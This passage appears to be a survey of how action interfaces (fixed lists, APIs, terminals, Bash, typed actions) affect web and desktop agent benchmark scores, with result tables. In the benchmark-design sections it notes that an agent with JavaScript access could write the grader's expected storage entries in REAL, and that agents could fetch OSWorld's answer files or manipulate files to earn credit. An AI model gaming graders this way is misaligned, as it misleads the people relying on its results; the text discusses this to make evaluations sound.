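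Miyai and colleagues found that GPT-5 made very few calculation errors. In one task that required average prices for more than 100 categories, it was wrong only in the second decimal place. It failed more often because it miscounted items, skipped pages or forgot to sort a list. A calculator doesn't help with any of these mistakes. A Python interpreter could, but only if the agent could load the page's contents into it without retyping them.

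The scratchpad, also a website, was meant to help with 169 tasks that required remembering large amounts of information. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 35.5% to 38.5% and GPT-5's fell from 50.3% to 47.9%. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Gemini used the scratchpad in 29 tasks and GPT-5 in 12. Sometimes the agents opened it for no reason, or went from it to an unrelated page and failed the task.

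In both trials, the agent had to leave the page it was working on to use the tool. Building the tool into the action list avoids this. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes a commercial travel-planning system with `take_note()` and `calculate()` actions, which the developers say reduce reasoning errors, but their ablation covers other parts of the agent, so the effect of these two actions is unknown.

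Miyai and colleagues also tested an agent built with OpenHands, a toolkit for software agents, that had a terminal and a file editor as well as a browser. It solved 33.1% of the 532 tasks. It matched the BrowserGym agent with GPT-5 on the code-hosting site, at 48.8%, but scored only 30.3% on shop administration. This result doesn't show that a terminal lowers scores, because OpenHands also has its own prompts, browser actions and method of condensing long observations, any of which could be responsible. Running the same OpenHands agent with and without the terminal would isolate the terminal's effect.

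### A list that changes with the page

A harness can hide an action only when it would be useless, as *WebOperator* does, instead of removing it for good. In a test with GPT-4o on WebArena-lite, a selection of 155 WebArena tasks, the success rate rose from 47.74% to 49.03%.

With the changing list, the agent solved 76 tasks instead of 74. It solved three more in shop administration and two more on the code-hosting site, but two fewer on the map and one fewer on the forum. Rerunning the same agent unchanged could produce differences of this size, so the experiment doesn't show that the changing list helped.

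The developers then made a larger change, adding a check that rejects an action before it reaches the browser if, for example, the button is disabled or the address doesn't exist. The agent gets an explanation and can try again. It solved 83 tasks with this check, seven more than before, although this gain too could be partly chance. The check is part of the action mapping and doesn't change the list of actions.

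### Separating actions from observations

In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied how agents refer to the elements they click. Each of the 2,910 tasks involves one part of a modern web page, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. People took about five seconds per task on average. In two conditions, the agent identified elements by number, using either an accessibility tree or labels drawn on the screenshot. In the third, it saw a plain screenshot and gave coordinates. All three conditions used the same BrowserGym-based harness and 20-step limit.

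| Model | Numbers, accessibility tree | Numbers, labelled screenshot | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

Switching from the accessibility tree to coordinates lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 34.2 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 2.3 points, an interaction effect of 36.5 points. GPT-5 mini was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with the accessibility tree and far behind it with coordinates, so a ranking of models can depend on which interface the benchmark uses.

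The experiment can't separate the effect of the actions from that of the observations, because an agent can only click on element 169 if its observations show which element has that number. Guan and colleagues also tested the six models in browser-use, a separate framework with more tools, and all of them scored higher there than in any of the three conditions above. They treat this as a reference point rather than a fair comparison, partly because browser-use allows up to four actions per step, so an agent can take up to 80 actions within the same step limit.

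*LiveCraft* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the action interface, though in an open-world game rather than a browser. The researchers replaced keyboard and mouse control with ready-made actions and kept the observations the same. With screenshots, three of the four models gained between 0.2 and 8.8 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 5.8. With text descriptions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 28.3 points, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 42.4 and GPT-6 Astra gained 48.0, but GLM-5.3-flash gained only 0.1.

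The likely reason is that the ready-made actions still required the agent to specify its target. With screenshots, it still had to find the target's coordinates, which was the hard part of the task. A browser agent has a similar problem if it has a `click` action but can't locate the button. Changing the action list may then have little effect until the observations improve.

### Adding actions that do more

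A harness can also offer actions that each replace a series of clicks. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested such actions with five models on 764 WebArena tasks. It used two existing systems in which a language model explores a website and writes short programs for common operations, such as searching for a product. The agents could call these programs in addition to their usual browser actions.

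In the first system, WALT, GPT-5 mini had written about eight programs per site. These programs raised Mistral Large's success rate from 35.3% to 40.2% and GPT-5 nano's from 24.4% to 28.6%, while GPT-5's fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. In the second, SkillWeaver, GPT-4o had written about 88 programs per site. Only GPT-5 nano improved on both WebArena and its visual counterpart. The agents never called many of these programs, some of which were too specialised to be useful in other tasks.

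Lou and colleagues conclude that such programs help reliably only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. They also had different models write the programs for one site in each system. GPT-5 nano improved every time, but GPT-5 mini improved reliably only with programs by GPT-5. The differences are often small, but the pattern is plausible, since a strong model gains little from a weaker model's method for a task it can already do. Human-written APIs, by contrast, helped all five models.

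Without any added tools, GPT-5 solved 52.9% of the tasks with WALT's browser agent, 39.2% with SkillWeaver's and 36.5% with the one used for the API tests. The rest of the harness therefore made a difference of up to 16.4 points, more than GPT-5 gained or lost from the added tools in any of the three systems. Readers would learn almost nothing about the effect of tools by comparing WALT with tools to SkillWeaver without them.

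A powerful action can also make the list shorter. The agent in *WebNavigator* (2026) has only six actions. One of them takes the agent directly to a page it describes in words, and also replaces the tab actions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent solved 72.9% of the WebArena tasks that span several sites, the group in which AgentOccam had made no progress. But a program had explored the sites beforehand and built a map of their pages, which the action uses to find the way. The agent had fewer actions than its competitors but also much more information, so its score is not evidence that a short list alone helps.

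Counting actions is not a good way to compare action lists, because one action can do the work of several. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, one action fills in all the fields of a form and submits it, which would take several actions in WebArena. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses 13 browser actions and *SkillAny* (2026) uses 15. *SkillAny* gives the same 15 to all the methods it compares, so different action lists can't explain the differences between them. The methods might rank differently with AgentOccam's eight actions, but finding out would require running all of them again.

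## Arguments for and against a fixed action list for web agents

Some new web benchmarks still use a fixed list of actions. *ANGLER* (2026) gives agents ten actions and doesn't let them open tabs or leave the site they are working on. *LoWAgent* returns an error message for any output outside its list. Other recent benchmarks don't restrict how agents operate the browser. Which design is better depends largely on what the score should measure.

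### The case for a fixed list

One argument for a fixed list is that it makes it possible to compare models. If two agents have the same actions, a difference between their scores can't come from the actions. Most people who read a leaderboard want to know which model is better, regardless of what tools each team built, so every model should get the same list.

A counterargument is that the rest of the harness can matter as much as the action list. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, tested agents on 152 tasks on imitation Russian-language websites. Two of their harnesses use the same software, browser-use, to carry out actions, but have different prompts. With browser-use's own prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 71.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 70.4%. With prompts from OpenManus, another agent framework, Gemini solved 82.2% and GPT-5.6 Luna only 59.2%.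 Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain why Gemini's lead grew from less than one point to 23. A benchmark would have to fix the prompts and memory as well as the actions to attribute a difference in scores to the model, and even then the result might hold only for that harness.

A second argument for a fixed list is that it makes comparisons between agents fairer. The available actions affect what a task tests and how hard it is. The March question, for example, tests navigation if the agent has to click, and system administration if it can query the database. A leaderboard should rank agents on the same task, so they should all have the same actions.

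Opponents of a fixed action list can answer that the result defines the task. A customer who asks for a total wants the right number and doesn't care how the agent found it. But this argument holds only if the grader ignores the method too. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) ran into this problem when it tested a code-based agent, Baya, on WebArena Verified, a corrected version of WebArena. Some of the new graders check for a particular network request from the browser, so an agent can complete the task another way and still fail. For many tasks, the researchers kept WebArena's older graders as well and gave each agent credit if it satisfied any grader that suited its way of working. This is fairer to Baya, but two agents can now pass the same task on different evidence.

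A third argument is that web benchmarks are meant to test whether agents can use websites as people do. An agent that gets its answer from an API doesn't show that it can use the website, so these benchmarks should exclude APIs. Agents do bypass the interface when they can. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents on desktop applications, GPT-5.5 could use either the screen or the command line. It used the command line for every recorded action and got the highest score, so its score doesn't measure how well it can use the screen.

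This argument is hard to rebut if the benchmark is meant to measure website use, but it doesn't justify every fixed list. People don't click buttons by their BrowserGym identifiers or read pages as accessibility trees. A benchmark based on this argument should give agents screenshots and have them point to elements on the screen, as some benchmarks do.

The security argument for a fixed list is that researchers should accept only listed actions because they can't check every program before it runs. A program can do anything the machine running it allows, while a listed action can do only what its developers programmed. BrowserGym's developers give this reason for letting researchers restrict its Python interface. The usual reply is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. A list also protects less than it seems to, because an agent that can only click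 can still delete someone's files or buy the wrong laptop on a live website.

Finally, results from agents that click through pages should carry over to more websites than results from agents that use APIs. Every website has pages, but many have no API for what users want done. Song and colleagues mention that Amazon has none for shopping. A benchmark meant to predict how agents will do on ordinary websites should therefore test them without APIs. Miyai and colleagues give this reason for not assuming API access in WebChoreArena, and acknowledge that the benchmark therefore can't measure what agents could do with both clicks and APIs.

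One reply comes from *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026), which proposes that agents find and share the undocumented APIs that websites use internally. Website owners haven't promised to keep these APIs stable, though, and may not want agents to use them. The better reply is that an agent can write code without having an API, so the need to work on sites without one is a reason to leave out APIs but not to forbid code. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a terminal in which it wrote scripts to operate ordinary web pages. It completed 86.7% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which cover 136 live websites.

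### The case against

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on several of the arguments against fixed lists in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They gave four models 729 tasks in the business software ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Each model worked in three ways: with a list of ready-made API functions, with a browser, and with a terminal where it could write its own code to call the APIs. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task.

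| Model | Function list | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The browser agents had 21 tools, including one for running JavaScript, so only the function lists were truly fixed.

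The low scores in the first column illustrate the argument that a fixed list depends on its designers guessing in advance which actions agents will need. If they leave out a necessary one, even a perfect agent fails, so the score partly measures the designers' foresight. In one ServiceNow task, the agent with the function list found the iPad Pro it was supposed to order but had no function for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead and failed. The ServiceNow list had 83 functions, yet the four models solved only 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks with it. The agents with function lists came closest to the others on ERPNext, where they had only seven functions, but these could create, read, change or delete any kind of record.

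Defenders of fixed lists can reply that this is mainly a problem for lists of specialised functions. Clicks and keystrokes can do almost anything a website lets a person do, and designers can test a list by having someone solve every task using only the actions on it.

Another objection is that a single action list may favour models trained on similar actions, even if they are no better at the task itself. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes last with a browser and second with a terminal, so the interface can change a ranking, although this doesn't show that training is the cause. The best reply is that no interface is neutral. Letting agents write their own code favours models with more training in programming, and a user who needs a browser agent wants to know which model works best in a browser, whatever the reason.

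A fixed list also makes an agent's score too low if the benchmark should measure the best the agent can do and the best method requires an action that isn't on the list. For example, *Webwright* reports results for GPT-5.4 on Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks that span several websites. The model scored 33.5% with an agent that chose one screen action at a time, and 60.1% when it could write code in a terminal. Some of this gain may not come from the code, because Lu and colleagues also made the agent check its work before finishing and summarised its history every 20 steps.

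More freedom doesn't always raise the score, however, as Miyai and colleagues' failed trial with Python actions showed. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same with a shell when they tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 tasks from WebArena Verified. An agent with both a browser and a search tool solved 74.0%, compared with an average of 54.7% for three existing browser agents. The success rate fell when the researchers added file storage and shell commands for searching saved pages. The agent found relevant text in those pages but not the buttons it needed, and used up its turns looking for them. A score in an open action space can therefore also understate what a model can do.

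A fourth objection is that benchmarks should let agents write code, because they should predict how well agents will do in practice, and agents such as Claude Code work in a terminal. *CUAWright* (2026) cites a finding that recent models increasingly act through code even when the interface is built for screen control. Letting agents write code can also save developers money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with a browser and a terminal, but the browser cost almost six times as much.

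But deployed agents also need to click. Lu and colleagues, who argue for terminals, concede that clicking and typing are more general because they "work everywhere a human can work". Even where an API exists, using it isn't always more effective. On GitLab, GPT-5.4 solved 81.4% of the tasks with a browser and 71.3% with a terminal.

The last objection is that fixed lists become outdated. Designers build them around the weaknesses of current models, and as models improve, restrictions that used to help start to get in the way. Lu and colleagues say that, as models get better, "heavily engineered web agent harnesses become less helpful and more constraining". AgentOccam's short list has had mixed results with newer models, which fits this view. But a benchmark that keeps changing its list can't show how much models have improved since last year. It can avoid this problem by giving each list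 a version number and continuing to run the old one.

### What happened when web agents got APIs

*Beyond Browsing* (Song et al., Findings of ACL 2025) is a good test of these arguments because it compares three GPT-4o agents with different action spaces on the same WebArena tasks. The browsing agent had about 14 browser actions, the API agent wrote Python code to call the sites' APIs, and the hybrid agent could do both.

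| Site | Tasks | API endpoints | API quality | Browsing | API | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 180 | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 109 | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 187 | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 556 | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 106 | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Several sites | 48 | | | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
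| All | 812 | | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

The researchers assigned the quality ratings themselves, and the ratings cover both the endpoints and their documentation. The API agent did best on the two sites with good ratings and worst on the forum. The number of endpoints mattered less, since the agent did as well on the map with 53 as on the code-hosting site with 988. But the sites also have different tasks, so the table alone can't show that API quality caused the differences.

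An experiment on the forum gives more direct evidence. The forum originally had 18 endpoints and no documentation. The researchers had GPT-4o write documentation from the source code and, without looking at the WebArena tasks, added 13 endpoints, including one for voting on posts. The API agent's success rate rose from 9.4% (10 tasks) to 18.9% (20 tasks). This shows that missing endpoints held the agent back, though nobody tested the effect of better documentation by itself.

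In a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers judged that 50 were impossible with the APIs alone. The API agent solved 33 of the other 50. It failed 11 because of mistakes in its API calls and six because it misunderstood the task. The limits of the APIs explain why the hybrid agent did so much better on the forum and in shop administration. One task was to delete all the negative reviews of a product. No endpoint could do this, and the browsing agent ran out of steps. The hybrid agent used the API to find the product's page and then deleted the reviews in the browser.

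The 24-point gap between browsing and the hybrid suggests that a list of browser actions caps the score, but some of the gap may come from a poor browsing harness. The browsing agent was weak for its time. BrowserGym's GenericAgent, also with GPT-4o, solved 31.4% of WebArena by browsing alone, more than Song and colleagues' API agent. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because GenericAgent had twice as many steps and probably a newer version of GPT-4o.

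The effect holds with newer models. Lou and colleagues ran the hybrid agent with and without APIs on the 764 WebArena tasks that involve a single site.

| Model | Without APIs | With APIs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 49.9% | 13.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% | 42.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.3% | 38.9% | 19.6 |
| Mistral Large | 16.6% | 31.2% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.1% | 22.5% | 12.4 |

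GPT-5 mini with APIs did better than GPT-5 without them, so a leaderboard that mixed the two conditions could easily rank the weaker model first. This supports giving every model the same actions, but not necessarily limiting them to clicks, because the models rank in the same order with and without APIs. On VisualWebArena, APIs raised scores by only 3.4 to 8.2 points. Song and colleagues had expected APIs to be less useful there because many of the tasks involve images, which APIs do little to support.

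*Beyond Browsing* also supports the argument that results obtained with clicks carry over to more sites. The researchers had to find and prepare the API documentation for every site by hand, and even wrote some of the forum's endpoints themselves. An agent on an unfamiliar website wouldn't have this help. Using APIs also raised the average cost of a task from about $0.10 with browsing to $1.20 with APIs alone and $1.40 with both, mainly because the lists of endpoints made the prompts long. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents, which got no documentation in the main experiment, were cheaper than their browser agents. Whether code saves money therefore depends on how much the agent has to read first.

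### Typed actions

Clicking through web pages takes many steps, and APIs often cover only part of what users want to do. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need a web interface designed for them, because language models are a poor match for pages designed for people. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) propose such an interface in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, a position paper by researchers from Microsoft and two universities that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

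A typed action, or "web verb", is a named function that performs one operation on a website and has defined input and output types. It can also have preconditions that must be true before it runs, postconditions that must be true afterwards, and a log of every call. For the March question, a shop might offer `get_orders(start, end)`, with the precondition that the customer is logged in and the postcondition that every order returned falls between the two dates. If the agent gave the wrong total, the log would show whether it had requested the wrong month.

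Each typed action is a function that uses either an API or a script that clicks through the site's pages, and the agent calls it the same way in both cases. The agent writes a short program that calls these functions and can include loops and conditions. Typed actions are a compromise between clicks and free code because developers can test the fixed list of functions in advance, while the agent can still combine them in ways that nobody planned.

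Jiang and colleagues wrote functions for more than ten websites and report that all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tried succeeded. They describe two of these in detail and compare them with a browser agent:

- **A trip to Anchorage.** The user wants to visit six museums in three days and asks for hotels ranked by their total distance from all six. With typed actions, the agent's program looked up the distance between each hotel and each museum and added them up. The browser agent planned a single route through the museums and used its length instead, which answers a different question.
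- **Furniture for $1,000.** The user wants three candidates in each of seven categories, and then the combination with the best ratings within the budget. The agent's program checked the possible combinations, of which there are 2,187. The browser agent picked items one by one until it had spent too much, and left some categories empty.

These examples show that writing a program is useful for such tasks, but not that the program needs typed actions, because the browser agent's mistakes were in the calculation. A browser agent with Python or an agent with unrestricted code might also have avoided them, but the paper doesn't compare typed actions with either. It also gives no success rate for the browser agent on the full set of tasks, and the same team wrote and tested the functions.

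The preconditions and postconditions are also untested. The paper prints the code of one function, which gets directions from Google Maps and has no preconditions or postconditions. If the function can't find the directions on the page, it returns "N/A" as if this were a normal result. It also relies on labels in the page's code, such as `.Fk3sm`, which could change whenever Google updates the site. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that today's browser automation isn't good enough, and suggest that websites add permanent labels for agents to use.

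They also respond to the objection that typed actions will never cover the whole web. They argue that many unusual requests consist of common operations, and that outside developers can write functions for sites that don't provide any. Bechard and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the second point, because their function lists came from outside developers and had serious gaps. Their agents called functions one at a time and couldn't combine them in a program, but a program wouldn't have replaced a missing "order" function. A function can also cover too many steps. If a shop offers only one function for the whole purchase, an agent can't compare products before buying.

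Some independent evidence comes from nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), a company's test of 49 tasks on eight sites. Agents succeeded in 97% of attempts when the site provided functions to call, compared with 84% to 94% when they used screenshots or the page's structure. This suggests that such functions work well where they exist, but it doesn't show how many websites would provide them. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that typed actions still need suitable benchmarks.

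### Fixed defaults and separate tracks

A benchmark could also combine fixed and open conditions by requiring every team to run its agent with a default action list, then allowing a second score with extra tools if the team discloses them. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) lists the tools its agents had on each benchmark. On WebArena, they had a shell and file tools as well as browser control, but the paper doesn't report a second run with WebArena's original list, which has no shell. Readers therefore can't tell how much the shell contributed.

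*WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use both the screen and the command line, first compares many models in the same harness and then tests the strongest ones in several others. This shows how the models compare under equal conditions and how the best ones perform in other harnesses. But a model may drop out in the first stage because the harness didn't suit it. If Bechard and colleagues had tested only the best browser models in a terminal, they might have missed how well Gemini does there.

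With separate tracks, each interface has its own ranking. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) show what this could look like in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They built four online shops and gave agents the same 91 tasks through four interfaces: ordinary web pages, a search engine that had indexed the pages, each shop's own API functions, and a standard function that accepts questions in plain English. The scores, averaged over four models, combine the share of the right products that the agent found with the share of its answers that were right. The maximum score is 1.

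| Interface | Score | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.67 | 241,136 | 291 s |
| Search engine | 0.77 | 46,667 | 50 s |
| Shop APIs | 0.75 | 139,569 | 62 s |
| Plain-English queries | 0.76 | 71,214 | 53 s |

Agents using the web pages came last overall, but they did better than those using the search engine and the shop APIs on vaguely worded requests. Steiner and colleagues also point out that web pages work with the most shops, because the shops don't have to build anything new. Some of the difference in scores may come from search quality, because the other three interfaces used a search method that matches products by meaning, while agents on the web pages had to use each shop's ordinary search box. Separate tracks show which interface each agent used, but they don't explain why one track has higher scores than another.

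### Benchmarks that accept any agent

Some benchmarks leave the choice of actions to the agent's designer. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues present 112 tasks on copies of 11 popular websites. They criticise earlier benchmarks for restricting actions too heavily, and offer "unrestricted browser state access without fixed action/observation spaces" because this "reflects the current research landscape", where many agents already have their own actions. An agent can use Playwright or a lower-level connection to the browser, through which it can run any JavaScript and change network requests.

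An agent with this freedom could pass a task without using the website. The websites in REAL keep their data in the browser's local storage, and the grader checks whether the right entries have changed. An agent that can run any JavaScript could write the expected entries itself. A sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the storage is in the browser that the agent has to control. To prevent it, the grader would have to check data that the agent can change only by using the site.

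*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can wait for something to happen, such as a share price reaching $520. To give agents a "natural and unopinionated interface", it accepts any agent that can use the web and start from a terminal command, whatever browser software or type of observation the agent uses. The disadvantage is that the benchmark can't measure token use itself. It relies on the agent's own report, and can't calculate the cost without one.

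Maldaner and colleagues also show how much a single tool can matter. They tested the same browser agent with two different tools for waiting: `sleep`, which pauses for a set time, and `wait_for`, which monitors the page and has the model check whether any changes meet a given condition. GPT-5.4 completed 75 of the 100 tasks with `wait_for` and 68 with `sleep`, while GPT-4o and the small model Qwen 3.5 9B each did about equally well with either tool. When the tasks were extended to as long as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 with `wait_for`, at a median cost of $0.48 per task, and 56 with `sleep`, at $4.65. The differences in success could partly be due to chance, but the nearly tenfold difference in cost is far too large to be explained that way.

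## Adding Bash to agents that operate a computer through its screen

An agent that controls a desktop computer's mouse and keyboard can usually reach a command line. In one task from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux desktop, the agent has to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. It can do this in the spreadsheet program, as a person would, or run a short Python script on the file, and OSWorld's grader gives the same credit either way. A Bash tool makes scripting easier, so adding one can change what the task tests as well as the agent's score.

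### How OSWorld grades a task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents tasks that involve web browsers, office programs and other applications. Each task comes with instructions for setting up a virtual machine and a script that checks the machine's state after the agent finishes, regardless of the steps the agent took. For example, the script might compare a saved spreadsheet with a correct copy.

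The agent acts by writing Python code that uses pyautogui, a package for controlling the mouse and keyboard. For example, `pyautogui.click(906, 287)` clicks a point on the screen, and `pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 's')` presses the shortcut for saving. The agent can also use these actions to open a terminal window and type any command into it, so on a desktop with a terminal, a seemingly fixed list of mouse and keyboard actions amounts to an open action space. Adding a Bash tool only makes commands faster to use, because the agent can send them directly and get the results as text instead of opening the window first and reading each result from a screenshot.

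OSWorld's rules for official results don't forbid shell commands or code. The maintainers normally run each submitted agent themselves, and its developers must disclose how it works. Some tasks require the agent to have the machine's administrator password. The leaderboard marks whether each entry had a separate channel for running code. In Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (August 2026), the best agent with such a channel scored 90.2%, compared with 86.0% for the best agent without one.

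OSWorld's maintainers have also changed some graders to accept methods they hadn't expected. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) mentions a task they had marked as impossible, customising the background of the code editor VS Code, which agents could do with an extension. In other tasks, the maintainers ruled out workarounds in the instructions, for instance by telling the agent to use only the built-in features of GIMP, an image editor. These instructions restrict the methods allowed in individual tasks but leave the action space open.

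### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI, a research institute, classified the tasks by how much an agent needs the graphical interface to do them. One researcher classified every task and another checked a random sample. They concluded that about 15% require only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Some tasks in the first group are clearly meant for the terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. Others can also be done in the graphical interface. For example, an agent can install a VS Code extension by clicking through menus or by running a single command.

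Agents do use these alternatives. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code. Just as agents can find answers to question-answering tests through web search, they could in principle download the correct file from OSWorld's public dataset, but Epoch AI knew of no agent that had.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) ran two coding agents inside OSWorld's virtual machines to test how much they could do from the command line, without adding a special method for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. After an audit of the results, the scores rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same models scored 78.7% and 78.0% as agents that operate the screen. Even the unaudited scores are higher than the 45% of tasks in Epoch AI's two groups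 combined, so Epoch AI may have underestimated how many tasks can be done from the command line. However, the coding agents could also have controlled the mouse through commands in some tasks.

The leaderboard can't show how much a code channel helps, because its entries differ in other ways too. Four of them use Claude Opus 4.5 with a limit of 100 steps and don't pick the best of several attempts. The three with a code channel scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3%, and the one without scored 67.1%.

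OSWorld's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. It is meant to test work through the graphical interface, so it gives agents screenshots and control of the mouse and keyboard. Terminal commands nevertheless made up 24.7% of the agents' actions, and GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on operations with code, APIs or files. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets its agent run shell commands directly in the same machine, so its scores were obtained with different tools from most of the official ones.

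*OSWorld 2.0* took two precautions against misleading scores. It looked for ways an agent could earn credit without doing what the user asked, such as by manipulating files or the browser's storage. When it analysed which difficulties agents could handle, it also counted a difficulty as untested if the agent had taken a shortcut past it, even if the agent got credit for the result.

### MCPWorld with and without Bash

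None of these comparisons removes Bash while keeping the rest of the agent the same. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now long outdated. Its benchmark has 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop applications, which agents can operate through the screen or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer functions to language models. The agent had five minutes per task and worked in three modes: screen control, MCP functions, and both together. The researchers then repeated the tests without Bash.

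| Tasks | Mode | With Bash | Without Bash | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Screen | 70.65% | 67.00% | +3.65 |
| All | MCP | 53.23% | 43.00% | +10.23 |
| All | Hybrid | 75.12% | 65.50% | +9.62 |
| Easy | Screen | 90.41% | 91.67% | −1.26 |
| Easy | MCP | 63.01% | 55.56% | +7.45 |
| Easy | Hybrid | 90.41% | 87.50% | +2.91 |
| Medium | Screen | 72.29% | 63.86% | +8.43 |
| Medium | MCP | 51.81% | 40.96% | +10.85 |
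| Medium | Hybrid | 74.70% | 66.27% | +8.43 |
| Hard | Screen | 35.56% | 33.33% | +2.23 |
| Hard | MCP | 40.00% | 26.67% | +13.33 |
| Hard | Hybrid | 51.11% | 28.89% | +22.22 |

MCPWorld's main results are for agents with Bash enabled, including those in the rows labelled "GUI-only" and "MCP-only". The "GUI-only" agent could also run commands and had a separate tool for editing files, so its score of 70.65% is not comparable with that of an agent that can only click and type.

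With about 200 tasks, the gains of roughly ten points in the MCP and hybrid modes are a little larger than chance would usually produce. The gain of 3.65 points in the screen mode could easily be due to chance.

According to their description of the set-up, Yan and colleagues removed the file-editing tool along with Bash and used a system prompt without the advice on Bash, although they write that they kept everything else the same. The percentages without Bash also fit 200 tasks instead of 201, with one easy task missing. The missing task hardly affects the results, but removing the editing tool might, because many of the tasks involve files. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of two tools and the instructions for using them.

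The effect was largest on hard tasks, where the hybrid agent solved 23 of 45 with Bash and 13 without. One reason may be that MCPWorld rates difficulty by how many steps a person needs in the graphical interface, and a task with many steps may need only one command. One hard task, for example, is to rename all the files in a folder that have a certain ending. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the screen mode the agent solved only one more hard task with Bash than without. Yan and colleagues suggest that Bash works best together with MCP functions, which control the application while Bash handles files and the system.

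The benefit of MCP functions also seems to depend on Bash. Adding them to screen control raised the success rate by 4.47 points when the agent had Bash and lowered it by 1.50 points when it didn't. MCPWorld's main finding, that the hybrid agent does best, therefore holds only with Bash, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Finished tasks with missed checkpoints

MCPWorld records intermediate steps as well as results. The researchers monitored events inside the applications, such as a program opening a certain file, and marked the important ones as key steps. An agent that fails a task can still get credit for the key steps it completed.

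In the MCP mode, the agent with Bash completed more tasks but not correspondingly more key steps, because it could use Bash to reach the goal while skipping some of the checkpoints. Yan and colleagues deliberately allowed these shortcuts. For example, one task is to open a file in VS Code, replace a name in it and save it. A single command can change the name, but it would leave a checkpoint for opening the file in VS Code incomplete.

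This makes key-step completion hard to interpret for an agent that has Bash. A low rate can mean that the agent got stuck early or that it found a faster way to finish.

### MyPCBench and the effect of a hint

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as personal assistants on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, a character from the television series *The Office*. The computer has 17 web applications containing data such as 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. Each of the 184 tasks has a list of criteria, and a language model judges whether the agent met each one, based on the agent's actions and screenshots. A task counts as perfect if the agent meets all its criteria, while the rubric score gives partial credit.

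All six models had Bash in the main experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 55.4% of tasks perfectly. The researchers also tested the OpenAI and Qwen models without Bash, so that they could control the computer only through its screen. They didn't run this test on Claude, whose standard agent includes Bash, so the effect of Bash on the best model is unknown.

| Model | Perfect, screen only | Perfect, with Bash | Rubric score, screen only | Rubric score, with Bash |
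|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.9% | 29.3% | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.5% | 19.0% | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 10.3% | 7.6% | 39.0 | 42.5 |
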